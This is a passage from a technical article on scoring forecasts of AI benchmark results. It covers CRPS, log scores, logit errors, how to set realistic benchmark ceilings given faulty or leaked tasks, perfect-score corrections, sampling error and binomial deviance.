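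Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to 80, 90 and 98 percent, another says 92.5 percent, and the actual score is 96. The distances from the outcome to the first forecaster's three possible scores are 16, 6 and 2 points, which average 8. The average distance between two independent draws from that forecast is also 8, and the CRPS subtracts half of it, giving 8 − 4 = 4 points. The forecast of 92.5 percent has a CRPS of 3.5 points, which is better.

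To calculate the CRPS in logits, the analyst converts the outcome and every possible score to logits and applies the same formula. The spread-out forecast now scores 0.61 and the single number 0.67, so their order reverses. The spread-out forecast does better because it includes 98 percent, which is close to 96 in points and fairly close in logits, while 92.5 is far from 96 in logits.

scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of a software package, gives another way to understand this change. Applying the CRPS after a transformation that preserves order is the same as multiplying the squared gap at each x by the slope of the transformation. For the logit, that slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a score of 50 percent and 101 at a score of 99. A gap at 99 percent therefore counts about 25 times as much as the same gap at 50 percent.

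A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains that the CRPS stays proper if the analyst transforms the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, since this only redefines what people are forecasting. Transforming the finished scores instead can make the rule improper. In the paper's simulation, taking the logarithm of the CRPS values gave the best expected score to a forecast with a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1, which would reward overconfidence.

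Dividing by the observed outcome can cause the same problem, which is another argument against percentage error. For the same reason, an analyst should score forecasts by calculating both logits, not by dividing the point error by a(1 − a). That shortcut gives a result close to the logit error for small misses and is fine for interpreting a single error.

If forecasts are judged by the absolute size of the error, the best single-number forecast is the median outcome, which is the same in points and logits. For example, when scores of 80, 90 and 98 percent are equally likely, the best forecast is 90 percent. With squared error, the best forecast is the mean, which depends on the scale. If 80 and 98 percent are equally likely, the mean is 89 percent in points, but averaging the logits and converting back gives 93.3 percent.

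The log score makes the choice of scale irrelevant to comparing forecasts, even when the forecasts are distributions. It is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Density is probability per unit, so it changes when the unit changes. At a score of 96 percent, a logit corresponds to about 3.84 points, so densities of 0.08 and 0.04 per point become 0.31 and 0.15 per logit. Both grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2, and the difference between the two log scores stays at ln 2, or 0.69. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that every smooth one-to-one transformation leaves this difference unchanged.

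Du also shows that the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently when the outcome is transformed. In an example with two forecasts of wind speed, one has the better CRPS when the analyst scores the speed, but the other does when the analyst scores the speed cubed, which determines wind power. This happens for observed speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9. Du concludes that evaluators should always include the log score.

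The log score, however, becomes infinite if the forecaster gave the outcome a density of zero, so a single careless forecast can ruin an otherwise good record. The CRPS stays finite in that case, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) treats the choice between a harsh score and a lenient one as dependent on the application. Bosse and colleagues add that the log score is hard to apply to forecasts given as a few quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Surveys of AI progress usually collect forecasts of this kind, so the CRPS or an approximation to it is often the practical choice, though its users do have to choose a scale.

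### The case for transforming COVID-19 forecasts

Bosse and colleagues give three reasons for scoring forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths on a logarithmic scale. Only part of their argument applies to benchmark scores, because case numbers have no upper limit comparable to 100 percent.

One reason to use the logit scale is that error on a log scale measures relative error. It stays close to symmetric percentage error even when the forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three. For the logit, this is relative error in the odds. Near 0 or 100 percent, it is almost the same as relative error in the rate of the rarer outcome, which is easy to explain to a reader. It is harder to interpret in the middle of the scale. For example, at a score of 50 percent, an odds ratio of 1.5 means 20 percent more successes and 20 percent fewer failures.

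Another reason is that the log scale measures errors in the growth rate. If cases grow exponentially, the error in the logarithm of the case count is the horizon times the error in the average growth rate. The formula derived above for benchmarks is the same, with odds in place of cases, so this argument applies fully to benchmarks as long as the odds grow exponentially. Without the transformation, underestimating epidemic growth produces a smaller error than overestimating it by the same amount. For benchmark scores above 50 percent, the bias is reversed. When the actual score is 90 percent, overestimating the logit by 1 gives an error of 6.1 points, and underestimating it by 1 gives an error of 13.2 points.

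The remaining reason is that each forecast should have a similar influence on the average. Even an ideal forecaster has a higher CRPS when the outcome is more uncertain, and for case numbers the uncertainty grows with the size of the outbreak. On the original scale, large countries and epidemic peaks therefore dominate the average. If the standard deviation is proportional to the expected number of cases, taking logarithms removes this effect. To check this, Bosse and colleagues estimated that scores were proportional to the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. The logarithm is suited to a power of 1 and the square root to a power of 0.5, so the logarithm fit better, though not perfectly.

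The source of the uncertainty determines whether this last argument applies to the logit. If forecasters are equally unsure about the growth of capability at every level, their uncertainty in points is proportional to p(1 − p), and the logit makes it equal at every score. But part of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of tasks, and the logit exaggerates that part near the limits. On a test of 500 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is 2.2 points at a score of 50 percent and 0.4 points at 99 percent. In logits, the same error rises from 0.09 to 0.45. The logit works best for large test sets and long horizons, where uncertainty about growth is larger than the noise in the score.

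Bosse and colleagues tested whether the scale matters in practice by rescoring forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many research teams. They compared seven models that predicted cases and deaths in 32 locations, up to four weeks ahead, between March 2021 and December 2022. They scored the forecasts with a quantile-based approximation to the CRPS and added 1 to every number before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

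For any single outcome, the models ranked mostly the same on both scales, but the rankings changed noticeably once the researchers averaged scores over many dates and places. On the original scale, the largest penalties were for predicting further growth after a peak had passed. The log scale reduced those penalties and increased the penalties for missing a new wave while numbers were still low. As a result, one model that often predicted too many cases moved up. The Hub's simple baseline model scored worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the individual forecasts, was best on both scales.

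Benchmark forecasts should show a similar pattern. Changing from points to logits will seldom reverse the order of two forecasts of the same score. For single-number forecasts, it can do so only if one is too high and the other too low. It will more often change which method has the best average over many benchmarks, because it gives less weight to scores in the middle and more to scores near the limits. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting the log scale alongside the original one, and the same advice makes sense for logits.

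### Predicting in logits and scoring in points

An analyst can score predictions on a different scale from the one the method used to make them. An early example comes from wind power, which can't fall below zero or exceed a wind farm's capacity. *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting* (2020) found that methods based on a generalised logit did better close to these limits.

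Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a much larger comparison on AI benchmarks. Using the dataset of 84 models and 133 benchmarks described in the previous section, they tested seven transformations with each of twelve prediction methods. The transformations included the logit, the logarithm, the square root and the probit, which converts a score to the point on a normal bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. They also tested leaving the scores unchanged.

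BenchPress, the predictor Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose, works in four steps. It first converts percentage scores to logits, after moving scores at the very ends of the scale slightly inwards so that no logit is infinite. It then rescales the logits so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Next, it fills in the missing scores by combining an overall level, an adjustment for each model, an adjustment for each benchmark and a correction based on two underlying factors. Finally, it converts the predictions back to percentages. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the errors only after this last step.

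With this method, the logit and the probit had nearly equal median errors of 4.63 and 4.62 points. Unchanged scores had a median error of 5.17 points, so either transformation removed about a tenth of the error. The logarithm did worse than no transformation, with a median percentage error of 9.7 percent, compared with 8.3 for unchanged scores and 7.8 for logits. This would be expected if scores near 100 percent need stretching, because the logarithm compresses them. In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on 129 models and 253 benchmarks and again found almost no difference between the logit, at 4.43 points, and the probit, at 4.47.

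The tie doesn't show that the logit and the probit are equally good near the limits. Between about 10 and 90 percent, the two curves are almost the same apart from a constant factor, which the rescaling step removes, so they differ mainly at the extremes. Going from 90 to 99 percent roughly doubles the logit, from 2.20 to 4.60, but raises the probit only from 1.28 to 2.33. This difference barely affects a median error in points, because errors near the limits are small in points. To choose between the two for scores above 95 percent, researchers would have to evaluate those predictions separately, using failure rates or odds.

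Predicting in logits and scoring in points is reasonable for BenchPress's purpose. Zeng and Papailiopoulos want to tell someone roughly what a model would score, so that they can decide whether an expensive test is worth running. For that decision, predicting 97 percent when the actual score is 98 is good enough. Their data also come from many sources, and they note that rerunning a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, while different testing software can change it by more than 5. A change from 97 to 98 percent moves the logit by 0.42, so scoring this dataset in logits would give a lot of weight to differences that may be noise.

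Logits are the better choice when the question is how fast AI systems are improving or how often they will fail. A company that plans to have people check a system's mistakes needs to know whether it will fail on 3 percent of tasks or 1 percent, because the higher rate means three times as much work. For a forecaster of AI progress, a small miss near 0 or 100 percent can mean a large error in the growth rate. Both need scores from large test sets under consistent conditions, since otherwise the logit error may mostly reflect noise.

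## Setting the real floor and ceiling before scoring

The logit treats 0 and 100 percent as the lowest and highest possible scores, but lucky guesses and faulty questions give many benchmarks a narrower range in practice. For example, a question may have a wrong answer key, or a programming task's tests may reject correct code, so even a perfect model may score below 100 percent.

### Rescaling a score

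To correct for both limits, an analyst can express the score as a share of the range between them:

rescaled score = (p − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page, so blind guessing scores about 25 percent. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is p = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (p − 0.25)/0.75. This is the rescaled score with a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 100 percent. Under this assumption, a model that scores 40 percent knows 20 percent of the answers, and one that scores 90 percent knows 86.7 percent.

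In the logit of the rescaled score, the width of the range cancels out:

rescaled logit = ln((p − floor)/(ceiling − p))

The choice of floor changes the logit error a lot for scores near the floor and very little for scores near the top. If a forecaster expects 30 percent on a four-option test and the model scores 40, the error is −0.44 with a floor of 0 but −1.25 with a floor of 25. The second error is larger because the forecaster expected the model to beat guessing by only 5 points, and it beat guessing by 15. For a forecast of 90 and a score of 95, the same change of floor moves the error only from −0.75 to −0.77. With either floor, counting failures instead of successes changes only the sign of the error.

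The guessing floor is approximate because models can rule out some options without knowing the answer. A model that rules out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time. Bad luck can also push a score below the floor, where the rescaled logit is undefined.

Epoch AI rescales scores in this way before combining 59 benchmarks into its capability index. It sets the guessing level to 0 and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest possible score to 1. For the first version of FrontierMath, it gives error rates of 43 percent for Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 40 percent for Tier 4, a small set of research-level problems. The ceilings are therefore 57 and 60 percent. The floor is close to 0 because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess. A score of 40.7 percent on the main set rescales to 71 percent.

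### How the ceiling changes one miss

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 percent and the actual score was 80.9. The table gives the error in this forecast under three ceilings, with a floor of 0. The last column is the logit error divided by the actual yearly rise in the logit from the survey's starting score of 55 percent.

| Ceiling | Forecast's distance below it | Actual score's distance below it | Point error | Logit error | Forecast too early by |
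|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 | 19.1 | +7.1 | +0.55 | 5 months |
| 95% | 7.0 | 14.1 | +7.1 | +0.78 | 7 months |
| 90% | 2.0 | 9.1 | +7.1 | +1.60 | 11 months |

The point error stays the same because it depends only on the two published scores. The logit error also depends on how much room each score leaves below the ceiling. The actual score left 1.6 times as much room as the forecast with a ceiling of 100, and 4.6 times as much with a ceiling of 90.

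The ceiling can also change which of two forecasts was closer. Suppose another forecaster had predicted 70 percent. With a ceiling of 100, the error is −0.60 for the forecast of 70 and +0.55 for the forecast of 88, so 88 is slightly closer. With a ceiling of 95, the errors are −0.72 and +0.78, so 70 is closer. As with the change from points to logits, the ranking can change only when one forecast is too high and the other too low.

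### Expert audits

The most direct way to estimate a ceiling is to have experts look for faulty questions. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) identified 85 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid, because the bug report was unclear or the tests were too strict. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6 percent of the benchmark. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10 percent. Brand and Denain concluded that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks are faulty, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent.

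Eight months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported many more faults. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. Most of these had tests that required details missing from the bug report, such as the name of a new function, or that checked for features not in the report. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6 percent.

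In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported an average score of 96.0 percent over five trials, which is above the ceilings implied by both audits. The model failed about 20 tasks per trial, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty.

The same thing happened on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken, but the best pass rate is 80.3 percent. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes can pass. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, this was the fault reviewers chose most often. Because lenient tests make a task easier, an analyst who subtracts the percentage of broken tasks from 100 will set the ceiling too low.

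Evidence for GPQA Diamond is weaker. Experts answered each other's questions, and one of the dataset's creators describes the results in a post on NYU's website. On the full set, the experts gave the intended answer 65 percent of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, they explained how they had made a mistake, which raises agreement to 74 percent. The Diamond set keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear mistake. The post therefore gives a range of 74 to 100 percent for the share of sound Diamond questions, with a guess that the true share is near the top.

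A self-published audit, *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), claims that at least 53 questions in the Diamond set, or 26.8 percent, are faulty. That is hard to reconcile with reported scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent in Artificial Analysis' own tests (*GPQA Diamond Benchmark*), and Vals AI's archived *GPQA Diamond* page lists a best score of 95.45 percent. A score of 96.3 percent means about 7 wrong answers, so if the audit is right, the model matched the answer key on at least 46 of the faulty questions. This could happen if the key's mistakes were predictable or the answers had leaked, but a simpler explanation is that far fewer questions are faulty.

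Audits can also miss faults. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7 percent of the problems were faulty, about a sixth of the rate it now gives for the main set. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a method that flags suspicious questions for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the flagged questions turned out to be faulty, but the number of faulty questions the method missed is unknown.

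An audit of one subject may not apply to the rest of a test either. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* quotes a finding by the research group FutureHouse that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test across dozens of subjects, are likely wrong. If that rate held for the whole exam, the ceiling would be about 70 percent, and Claude Opus 5's score of 64.7 percent with tools would be close to it. But the finding doesn't show that the mathematics or history answers are wrong as often.

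### Estimating the ceiling from results

An analyst can avoid judging individual questions by counting the tasks that any model has ever solved. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) did this for 290 problems. The best single run solved 29 percent, but all the runs together solved 165 problems, or 57 percent. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 raised its combined total from 29 to 46 percent, though each doubling of the number of runs added less. Extrapolating from such patterns, Epoch AI estimated that the existing models would never together solve more than 70 percent.

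This method mostly measures what models could do at the time. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks had been solved by at least one model it had run. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the top ten agents on the official leaderboard had together solved 91 percent. Claude Opus 5 alone scored 96.0 percent, which is higher than either combined total.

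Counting solved tasks does not work on multiple-choice tests, because enough attempts will produce a correct guess on almost every question. If each question has four options, ten random guesses per question would "solve" 94 percent of the test.

The highest score on record is a lower bound on the ceiling, although luck in a single run may inflate it somewhat. For example, the best score on GPQA Diamond rules out any practical ceiling much below 96 percent. The highest score should not serve as the ceiling itself, because the best model's logit would then be infinite.

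Another option is to fit an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling to past scores, but this works poorly until the scores have begun to level off. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent might reach 4.7, 11.9, 26.9 and 50 percent in successive years. A slightly steeper curve with a ceiling of 90 passes within one point of all four scores, yet three years later the first curve is at 95 percent and the second is at 87. The fit can be wrong even near the top. Krakauer's curve for GPQA Diamond levelled off at 92 percent, and the best score is now four points higher.

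### Leaked answers and wrong answer keys

Models can pass faulty tasks partly because of contamination, meaning that test questions or their solutions were in the training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly specified in the bug report. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1. OpenAI also tested models from three companies and got all of them to reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions.

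Contamination therefore raises the practical ceiling over time, and it also raises scores on sound tasks. Subtracting an error rate can't correct for this, because nobody knows how many passes depended on leaked material. A forecast that was right about models' ability may still be lower than the published score.

A model can also match a wrong answer key without having seen it. The NYU post describes a physics question with a mistake in one of its formulas. A physicist could still tell which option the question writer intended, because the others violated basic conditions. The post argues that once scores exceed the share of sound questions, further gains come largely from predicting the question writers' mistakes. On multiple-choice tests, a model can also match a wrong key by luck, since even a meaningless question has an option marked as correct.

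Near the ceiling, a few wrong answer keys can largely determine how models rank. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a post about the method described above, reports that up to 5 percent of the questions in the mathematics test GSM8K are faulty. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second place after the test was revised.

Lenient tests create the opposite problem, inflating scores by accepting incorrect solutions. Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests of SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's solutions that had passed the original tests. At that rate, a published score of 80 percent would fall to about 66 percent. Rescaling the same score to a ceiling of 90 percent would instead raise it to 89 percent.

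The right ceiling depends on what was forecast. For a forecast of the published score, the ceiling is the highest score a model could get by any route, including leaked fixes and predictable mistakes. For a forecast of ability, it is better to remove or repair the faulty tasks and rescore the answers.

### Forecasts above the ceiling

If the ceiling for SWE-bench Verified were 83.6 percent, the forecast of 88 would be above it and have no logit. Moving the forecast to just below the ceiling gives an error that depends on an arbitrary choice of how far below. The logit error is 3.3 at 83.5 percent and 5.6 at 83.59 percent.

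Dropping such forecasts would be worse, because it would remove the largest overestimates from the average. The analyst should keep the point error, report that the forecast was impossible under that ceiling, and calculate the logit error only under ceilings above the forecast.

If an actual score is above the ceiling, the ceiling was too low, at least for that model. The analyst should raise it for every forecast in the comparison.

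### Benchmarks corrected midway

Corrections can change the test between the forecast and the outcome. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released on 12 June corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on the blog of the marketing company Digital Applied, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

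Analysts should score a forecast for the old version of a benchmark against a result on the old version. If only results on the corrected version exist, they have to convert the forecast, and two methods are defensible. One divides the forecast by the true ceiling, so a forecast of 40 percent with a ceiling of 57 becomes 70 percent. The other divides it by the ceiling the forecaster assumed. A forecaster who trusted the original error rate of 7 percent assumed a ceiling of 93, so the same forecast becomes 43 percent. Both methods assume that models never pass faulty problems and that the faulty problems were no harder than the rest. Because the two results differ by 27 points, it may be better to leave the forecast unscored.

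Smaller changes can matter too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the company fixed faults affecting two problems and adjusted past scores. Each of the roughly fifty problems is worth about two points. On SWE-bench Verified, developers have sometimes left out tasks that did not run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its own tests use 484 of the 500 tasks. Omitting the other 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably far less, since models had already solved 11 of them. A major upgrade of Epoch AI's testing software in February 2026 had a larger effect, raising scores significantly. The analyst should therefore record the benchmark version, the set of tasks and the testing software with the outcome.

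### What the forecaster could have known

The best estimate of SWE-bench Verified's ceiling changed several times after the survey closed, and the logit error of the same forecast changed with it.

| Date | Evidence | Implied ceiling | Logit error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three engineers had vetted each task | About 100% | 0.55 |
| June 2025 | Brand and Denain's audit | 90–95% | 0.78–1.60 |
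| February 2026 | OpenAI's audit | 83.6% | Undefined |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5's score | 96–100% | 0.55–0.72 |

A forecaster can use only the evidence in the first row. Some respondents did allow for a ceiling, since Epoch AI found that they expected scores to level off at around 90 percent. The same restriction applies to the forecasting method in a backtest. If the analyst sets its ceiling from a later audit or record score, the method uses future information, and its errors will be too small.

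The scorer may use later evidence to set the ceiling, just as they use the later outcome to score the forecast. They should apply the same ceiling to every forecast of that outcome and choose it without looking at which forecaster it favours. They should also separate errors about the ceiling from errors about the growth rate. For example, 43 percent of the problems in the original FrontierMath were faulty, so someone who trusted the published error rate and forecast a score of 70 percent could have been right about how fast models were improving and still have missed by a long way.

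Later evidence doesn't always establish the ceiling for earlier models. The 96.0 percent score shows what a model could achieve in July 2026, possibly with help from contamination. Models released in 2025 may have had less exposure to the solutions, so their practical ceiling could have been lower.

Analysts should therefore report the point error and the logit error under at least two ceilings. One should be 100 percent, which needs no judgement and allows comparison with other studies. The other should be the most credible lower estimate that is still above both the forecast and the actual score. For the survey's forecast, 95 percent is a reasonable lower ceiling. The error is 0.55 logits with a ceiling of 100 and 0.78 with a ceiling of 95, which amounts to a miss of five to seven months. Under either ceiling, the forecasters clearly overestimated the pace of progress. But the ceiling determines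 whether the survey's forecast or the invented forecast of 70 percent has the smaller logit error, so the data can't show which was better on that scale.

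## Perfect scores, zero scores and small test sets

Even with a well-chosen floor and ceiling, the logit error is infinite when the score equals one of them and the forecast does not. Perfect scores are most common on small tests. The February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems. A model with a 98 percent chance of solving each one would get a perfect score 55 percent of the time. With the same chance on each question of a 500-question test, it would almost never get a perfect score.

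### Clipping

Analysts usually handle a perfect score by clipping it, which means replacing it with a value slightly below 100 percent before taking the logit. The measured error depends largely on the value they choose. If the forecast was 95 percent, clipping a perfect score to 99 percent gives an error of 1.65 logits, while clipping it to 99.9 percent gives 3.96. The odds after clipping are about 5 times the forecast odds in the first case and 53 times in the second, and there is no reason in the score itself to prefer either value.

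Clipping can be harmless when an estimate combines many results. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, clips scores to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent before converting them to logits. Changing the margin from 0.01 to 1 percent left its estimates of the models' abilities essentially the same. For a single perfect score, however, the same change reduces the error of a 95 percent forecast from 6.27 logits to 1.65.

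The constant added to keep logits finite can also affect estimated growth rates. Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, analysed the percentage of leaf area lost, which was zero for some leaves. They added the smallest non-zero value, 0.48 percent, to the numerator and denominator of the odds. The slope of the fitted line depended on the constant they added, and they advise trying several. On a chart of benchmark logits over time, the slope is the rate of progress.

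### A correction based on counts

A less arbitrary repair uses the number of questions. If a model answers x of n questions correctly, the corrected logit is

ln((x + 0.5)/(n − x + 0.5))

This correction adds half a success and half a failure, so the logit is always finite. A perfect score gets a higher logit on a longer test. If the forecast was 95 percent, the error for a perfect score is 1.17 logits on 30 questions, 3.04 on 198 and 3.96 on 500. Clipping a perfect score to 99 percent gives the same logit as this correction does on a 49-question test, and clipping to 99.9 percent gives the same logit as it does on a 499-question test.

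Adding the half is also justified statistically, because it removes the main part of a bias in the logit. The logit curves upwards near 100 percent, so lucky results raise it more than unlucky ones lower it, and its average is too high. According to a formula in *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* (Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler, 2016), this bias is about 0.15 logits for a true score of 90 percent on 30 questions.

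The correction works less well for scores very close to 0 or 100 percent. Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985) found in *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit* that the correction does not always reduce bias effectively. For a model with a true score of 98 percent on 30 questions, the corrected logit averages 3.52, while the true logit is 3.89. The corrected logit can't exceed 4.11, its value for a perfect score, so it tends to make very strong models look weaker than they are.

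The correction also does not make a small test more informative. On 30 questions, 29 and 30 correct answers differ by 1.13 logits, which is about eleven months of progress at the rate SWE-bench Verified scores rose in 2025. One question can decide which forecaster did better. Suppose one predicted 90 percent and another 97. If the model gets 28 questions right, their errors are −0.24 and +1.04 logits, so the forecast of 90 is closer. If it gets 29 right, the errors are −0.78 and +0.50, and the forecast of 97 is closer.

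### Sampling error in points and in logits

To see how much of an error could be luck, suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. Its mark on one question is 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error of the score = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. To convert this one to logits, divide it by p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic sigmoid:

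standard error of the logit = 1/√(np(1 − p))

The table gives both for tests the size of an HMMT round, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified.

| Questions | True score 50% | True score 90% | True score 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points, 0.37 logits | 5.5 points, 0.61 logits | 2.6 points, 1.30 logits |
| 198 | 3.6 points, 0.14 logits | 2.1 points, 0.24 logits | 1.0 points, 0.51 logits |
| 500 | 2.2 points, 0.09 logits | 1.3 points, 0.15 logits | 0.6 points, 0.32 logits |

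Near 100 percent, errors in percentage points shrink and errors in logits become noisier. Suppose a forecaster overestimates a model's logit by 0.5. On 500 questions, that is more than five standard errors at a true score of 50 percent but only 1.6 at 98 percent. On 30 questions at 98 percent, it is 0.4 standard errors, so sampling noise could easily hide the mistake or make it look twice as large.

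*Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020) gives the squared standard error of the logit as 1 divided by the number of successes plus 1 divided by the number of failures. Near the ceiling, the second term is much larger than the first, so the standard error is about 1/√(number of failures). With ten failures, it is about 0.32 logits, whether the test has 500 questions or 5,000.

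The formulas fail when the analyst substitutes a perfect score for p, because the standard error becomes zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a 20-question test of tool use, where some error bars vanished and others extended past 100 percent. The formulas can also be inaccurate for less extreme scores. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time.

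Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. After a perfect score on n questions, Wilson's 95 percent interval runs from n/(n + 3.84) to 100 percent. The lower end is 88.6 percent for 30 questions, 98.1 percent for 198 and 99.2 percent for 500. A forecast of 95 percent therefore falls inside the interval for 30 questions but outside it for 198.

### Binomial deviance

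Binomial deviance makes the same comparison without converting the score to a logit. It measures how much less probable the observed number of correct answers is under the forecast than under the best-fitting forecast.

The calculation starts with the binomial formula, set out by Rodríguez, in *Generalized Linear Models*. If the forecast f is right and the questions are independent, the probability of exactly x correct answers is

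C(n, x) × f^x × (1 − f)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x questions the model gets right. With a forecast of 95 percent, the probability of 30 correct answers out of 30 is 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent.

The analyst then calculates the same probability with the actual score, a = x/n, in place of the forecast. No other value of f makes the result more probable. For a perfect score, this probability is 1. Dividing it by the probability under the forecast, taking the natural logarithm and doubling it gives the deviance:

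D = 2 × [x ln(a/f) + (n − x) ln((1 − a)/(1 − f))]

The term C(n, x) cancels out. After a perfect score there are no failures, so the second part has the form 0 × ln 0. By the usual convention, which *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) also adopts, this counts as 0. The deviance of a perfect score is therefore −2n ln f, and for a score of zero it is −2n ln(1 − f). Here are three results on a 30-question test for a forecast of 95 percent:

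| Correct answers | Score | Corrected logit error | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 93.3% | +0.51 | 0.16 |
| 29 | 96.7% | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 100% | −1.17 | 3.08 |

If a forecast is exactly right, the deviance averages about 1 and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, though these figures are less accurate for small tests with scores near 0 or 100 percent. None of the three results is strong evidence against the forecast, but a perfect score on 198 questions would be, because its deviance would be 20.3.

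The deviance is infinite only if the forecast was 100 percent and the model failed a question, or the forecast was 0 and the model solved one. Analysts often avoid this by clipping the forecast. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, keeps probabilities at least one in a million away from 0 and 1 before calculating log scores.

Clipping gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *AlphaBet* (2026), which scores forecasts of events, illustrates this with a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster who thinks an event has a chance of 0.0005 can report 0 instead, which scores the same if the event happens and slightly better if it doesn't. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues for clipping when some outcomes are mislabeled, because a single wrong label can otherwise dominate the total. Faulty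 benchmark questions pose the same risk. A reasonable compromise is to announce the lowest and highest permitted forecasts in advance.

Deviance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the miss. For small misses, it is approximately the squared logit error divided by the squared standard error of the logit. In the AI Digest survey, the logit error was −1.03 for Cybench and +0.55 for SWE-bench Verified. But Cybench has 40 tasks and SWE-bench Verified has 500, so the deviances are 7.6 and 20.7. The evidence that the forecast was wrong is therefore stronger for SWE-bench, even though the Cybench forecast missed by more. Dividing by the number of tasks gives 0.19 for Cybench and 0.04 for SWE-bench, so Cybench again has the larger error.

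A single-number forecast also looks overconfident on a large test, because the binomial formula treats it as the exact true score. With a forecast of 95 percent, the probability of a perfect score on 500 questions is about 7 in a trillion, though few forecasters would be that sure. *Seer* (2026), which models how accuracy grows with training data, describes the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the true score. The true score is drawn from a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between 0 and 1, and the number of correct answers is then drawn using that score. If the curve has a mean of 95 percent and a standard deviation of about 5 points, the probability of a perfect score on 500 questions can be as high as 4 percent. When forecasters give a distribution, the analyst can apply the log score to the probability that this method assigns to the actual number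 of correct answers.

### The arcsine transformation

Another way to handle perfect scores is to replace p with arcsin(√p), the angle whose sine is the square root of p. This value is finite at 0 and 100 percent. Its sampling error is about 1/(2√n) at every score, because multiplying the standard error of the score by the slope of the transformation, 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), cancels p. Warton and Hui warn that this approximation is poor near 0 and 100 percent.

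But constant sampling noise does not make forecast errors comparable. For each scale, the table shows the sampling noise and the approximate effect of misjudging a model's logit by a small amount e. Scores are fractions, not percentages.

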